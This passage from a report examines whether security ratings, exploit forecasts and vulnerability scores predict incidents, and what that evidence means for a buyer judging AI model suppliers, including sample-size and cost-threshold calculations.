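In the MIT study, adding Bitsight's scores to a company's size and sector raised the AUC by 1.3 percentage points. The scores didn't noticeably improve predictions among the companies ranked riskiest, which are the ones a buyer with time for only a few reviews would check. Adding information about each company's suppliers, such as their number, security scores and past breaches, raised the AUC to 78.7%. This is some support for tracing supply chains, although Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a long list of suppliers may simply indicate a complicated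 company.

Technology data appear to help more in Sarabi and colleagues' results, but their test was easier. The organisations with incidents came from incident reports, while the others came from a list of popular websites. Educational institutions were so common in the incident database that a model could do well largely by recognising schools and universities. The researchers also examined most of the websites after the incidents, when some victims may already have changed their technology, so they avoid the word "forecast". Performance fell when they used archived pages from before the incidents, and they attribute the drop to gaps in the archive.

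Their most useful result for AI suppliers is that a model trained on the incident database had an AUC of 92.3% for similar incidents but only 79.3% for ransomware. If performance drops that much between two kinds of ordinary cyberattack, a buyer shouldn't assume that the score will work for poisoned models. The incident records were public and the researchers collected the website data themselves, though one of the three researchers works for a private company, SignetRisk Analytics.

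### Security practices and known vulnerabilities

Two tests of OpenSSF's Scorecard, which rates software projects' security practices, gave opposite results. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) examined 2,422 software packages, with funding from Cisco and the US National Science Foundation. Each extra point on the total score was associated with about 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, and the score explained only 4% of the variation. The packages averaged 72 million downloads, and Zahan and colleagues suggest that heavy use leads more people to test or attack a package, which results in more reports.

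Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, repeated the work on 146,951 npm packages, this time adjusting for each project's age, size, contributors, dependencies and downloads. Higher scores were now associated with fewer open vulnerabilities. This is better evidence, but Scorecard's total normally includes a check for known vulnerabilities, which may explain part of the relationship.

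The size of the effect is also unclear. The paper reports a coefficient of −1.4 as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point, but the model uses a logarithmic scale, on which −1.4 would normally mean about 75% fewer.

Results on repair speed were mixed. For about 22,000 packages, Zahan and Williams could measure how long a project kept using a vulnerable dependency after a fix was available. A regression suggested that high-scoring projects stopped using vulnerable dependencies sooner, but when the researchers matched them with similar low-scoring projects, the high-scoring ones were about 75 days slower. Code review was associated with more known vulnerabilities, perhaps because reviewers find them.

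The study measured scores and vulnerabilities at the same point in time, so it doesn't show that good practices came first. It also counted vulnerabilities rather than incidents.

### Exploit forecasts and severity scores

Security teams have better evidence about which known flaws attackers will use. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, while the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit it within the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) compared the two using scores from 1 December 2022 and attacks over the following 30 days.

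| Measure | EPSS, version 3 | CVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Selected flaws that attackers exploited | 78.5% | 6.5% |
| Exploited flaws that the score selected | 67.8% | 32.3% |

Later versions have had similar tests. Empirical Security's *EPSS* describes one in which the developers fixed version 4's scores on 1 February 2025 and then waited 30 days. They point out that the probabilities depend on the attacks in the training data, so a change in what the sensors detect can change the calibration. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that outsiders can't fully check the system because its owner doesn't share the underlying data, model or code.

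Martinuz and Ceravolo, at the University of Milan, independently tested both scores by reconstructing them as they stood 30 days after each flaw was published. They assumed a team had time to check only 5% of the flaws, then counted how many flaws in each score's selection the US government later listed as exploited.

| Flaws published | Later listed | EPSS caught | CVSS caught | Possible range for CVSS |
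|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 3–9 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 1–5 |

The range exists because many flaws share the same CVSS severity score. In the 2025 group, flaws tied at 9.8 filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list, so most of the list depended on the tie-breaking rule. EPSS would have done better than CVSS in 2025 under any tie-breaking rule. In early 2026, the result depended on the rule, and 11 events are too few to show which score is better. Both scores together missed 21 of the 40 flaws in the 2025 group. The test covers version 4 of EPSS, which version 5 replaced in June 2026.

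EPSS predicts a defined event within a defined period, and its predictions can be tested against new evidence every month. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* mentions about 12,000 exploited vulnerabilities a month. No AI supply-chain score has nearly as many outcomes to be tested against.

### What transfers to AI suppliers

| Finding | Where it probably applies | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
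| Outside-in ratings are related to insurance claims | Theft of customer data from the developer of a hosted model | Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors |
| Size and sector predict much of the risk | The choice of simple predictors in any test of AI suppliers | The exact AUC, which depends on the suppliers and incidents |
| Some practices go with fewer open vulnerabilities | Libraries that load or run a model | The model's weights, which Scorecard doesn't examine |
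| Exploit forecasts usually rank flaws better than severity scores | Published flaws in AI software | Faults with no entry in a vulnerability database |

For the shoe retailer, the evidence is most relevant to the ordinary software and companies around its models. If the hosted model's developer has a poor outside-in rating, the retailer has reason to ask how that developer protects customers' questions.

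The evidence is less useful for assessing a small developer like Larkfield. Such companies often run everything on rented cloud servers, so an outside scan may find nothing that clearly belongs to them. None of these studies tested whether provenance records or audits predict incidents, so the retailer has no data for deciding how much weight to give either one in a risk forecast.

### How many supplier-years a test needs

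Suppose AI suppliers with good scores have incidents at a rate of 2.5% a year and those with poor scores at 7.5%. A threefold difference would be an excellent result for a score, but a small test could easily miss it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With yearly rates *p* and *q*, the number of supplier-years needed in each group is approximately

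7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)².

Distinguishing annual incident rates of 2.5% and 7.5% would take about 294 supplier-years of data per group. A buyer with 20 suppliers in each group would need about 15 years to collect that much data, and would expect about 7 incidents in the better group and 22 in the worse one over that time.

| Yearly rate, good scores | Yearly rate, poor scores | Supplier-years needed per group |
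|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7.5% | 294 |
| 2.5% | 5% | 903 |
| 2.5% | 3.75% | about 3,040 |
| 0.25% | 0.75% | about 3,120 |

The 15-year figure also depends on each year being independent, which is unlikely. A supplier with careless staff this year will probably have them next year too. If the correlation between any two years of the same supplier is 0.1, then 15 years of data from 20 suppliers are worth only 125 independent supplier-years. No matter how many years are added, data from those 20 suppliers would never be worth more than 200, so the buyer needs more suppliers to reach 294.

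Three hundred suppliers in each group could provide the data in one year, but only if buyers pool their records. Even then, incidents with a shared cause would be weaker evidence than the same number of independent incidents.

Raters can also study events that happen more often than incidents, such as a supplier leaving a critical flaw unpatched for 30 days. They would get an answer sooner but would need evidence that those events lead to real harm.

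### Size, selection and changed behaviour

Even in a large sample, differences in supplier size can bias a comparison of incident rates. Suppose large suppliers have an 8% yearly incident rate and small ones 2%, whatever their scores. If 80% of the high-scoring suppliers are large, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones, the high scorers will have a rate of 6.8% and the low scorers 3.2%. A better score will appear to double the risk, even though it has no effect. Comparing suppliers of similar size removes this bias.

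A similar effect may explain a result from S&P Global, which also rates companies. Companies that disclosed at least one security breach had higher average scores in its information security category than companies that reported having none. Companies that disclosed nothing about breaches scored well below both groups. Bigger or more open companies probably earn better scores and also have, or disclose, more breaches.

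Suppliers aren't audited at random. Confident suppliers may volunteer, which makes audits look protective, while others may hire an auditor only after a serious incident, which makes audits look harmful. A fair comparison would match audited suppliers with unaudited ones that had similar products, sizes and past incidents before the audit. Better still, a large buyer could choose at random which of its suppliers to audit first.

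Ratings are also harder to test when suppliers act on them. A supplier that fixes the fault behind its poor score may have no incident, and the score will then look like a false alarm. If half the suppliers in the 7.5% group improve enough to reach 2.5%, the group's rate falls to 5%, and the test needs 903 supplier-years per group instead of 294. Buyers' reactions matter too, because attackers can harm fewer organisations through a supplier that has lost half its customers.

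One remedy is to keep trial scores secret from suppliers and buyers for a year, but nobody should hide a confirmed dangerous file for the sake of a study. For published scores, the rater can record the date of each fix and analyse the periods before and after it separately.

Predictions of rare, severe events are the hardest to test. If a buyer watches 20 suppliers for three years and sees no catastrophe, the yearly rate per supplier could still be as high as about 5% at the usual 95% confidence limit. Minor incidents are easier to count, but their causes may be different, so a score that predicts stolen passwords may not predict an insider planting a backdoor.

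A score can also track severity because both depend on company size. ISS found that its score ranked companies that had incidents by severity, measured as the number of people affected. But a breach at a company with 50 million customers can affect more people than one at a company with 5,000, and the ISS score already takes size into account.

### Setting a threshold from costs

A buyer with calibrated probabilities can work out when to reject a supplier. Let *L* be the cost of accepting a supplier that then has an incident, and *R* the cost of rejecting one that would have been fine. Rejection is cheaper on average when the probability of an incident is above

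*R* / (*R* + *L*).

The retailer might start its estimate of *L* with $175,000, the average cyber insurance claim for small and medium-sized companies from 2018 to 2022, which Mishra quotes from a NetDiligence study. It might add $15,000 for lost sales, bringing *L* to $190,000. If a needless rejection costs $10,000 in staff time and a slightly worse model, the threshold is 10,000 / (10,000 + 190,000), or 5%.

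In the example with 1,000 suppliers, the rater predicted incident rates of 30%, 10% and 2% for the high, medium and low bands, so buyers with this threshold would reject the high- and medium-risk suppliers. The medium band's actual rate was only 2%. Rejecting its 300 suppliers would avoid six incidents, saving $1.14 million, but the 294 needless rejections would cost $2.94 million. Buyers would lose a total of $1.8 million by trusting the predicted probabilities, even though the score ranked suppliers quite well.

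The high-risk band's actual rate was 6%, so rejecting those suppliers looks right, but only just. With 12 incidents among 200 suppliers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5% to 10%. The formula also assumes that the replacement supplier carries no risk. If it has a 2% chance of an incident itself, the threshold rises to

(10,000 + 0.02 × 190,000) / 200,000 = 6.9%,

and the retailer should keep the supplier with the 6% risk. A cheap check of the supplier may be better than either choice when the probability is this close to the threshold.

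The threshold should depend on how the model is used. If the assistant could issue refunds, an incident might cost $990,000, and the threshold would fall to 1%. A buyer can't adjust a cut-off such as RiskRubric's suggested 75 this way, because it isn't a probability. A fixed limit makes more sense for losses that the retailer couldn't survive.

### What insurers' claims could add

Insurers have much of the data that a good test requires. They know which companies they cover and for how long, so they can calculate incident rates as well as list incidents. They also learn about losses that never reach the news and how much those losses cost.

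Claims data can be used to test individual controls as well as overall ratings. Marsh McLennan's *Incident Response Planning Emerges as a Key Cybersecurity Control* (2025) reports that organisations which regularly practise responding to a breach are 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. Drills shouldn't stop many attacks from starting, so they may partly be a sign of a well-run company. An insurer could check this by comparing companies before and after they began the drills.

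Insurance claims are also an incomplete record of incidents because they exclude uninsured companies and many losses that policies don't cover. Insurers may have turned away the applicants with the worst security, too. Website encryption problems had a weaker relationship with Marsh McLennan's claims than with ransomware in earlier research, and Bitsight didn't know whether policy coverage or the payment of claims explained the difference.

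A normal claim file may record only that an attacker stole customer data, without naming the model or library that let the attacker in. To test AI supply-chain scores, an insurer would need to record each customer's AI components, versions and suppliers when the policy begins, and the component at fault in each claim. The rater could send its frozen scores to the insurer, which would match them with claims and publish only the totals. Bitsight and Marsh McLennan have shown that two companies can work this way without the rater seeing any claims.

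Such data could properly test scores for a buyer's own deployment within a year or two, but there may never be enough suppliers to test scores for the largest developers. If 10,000 policyholders use the same four hosted models, the insurer can quickly learn whether buyers that check signatures or limit what their assistants can access have fewer claims. It would still be comparing only four model suppliers.
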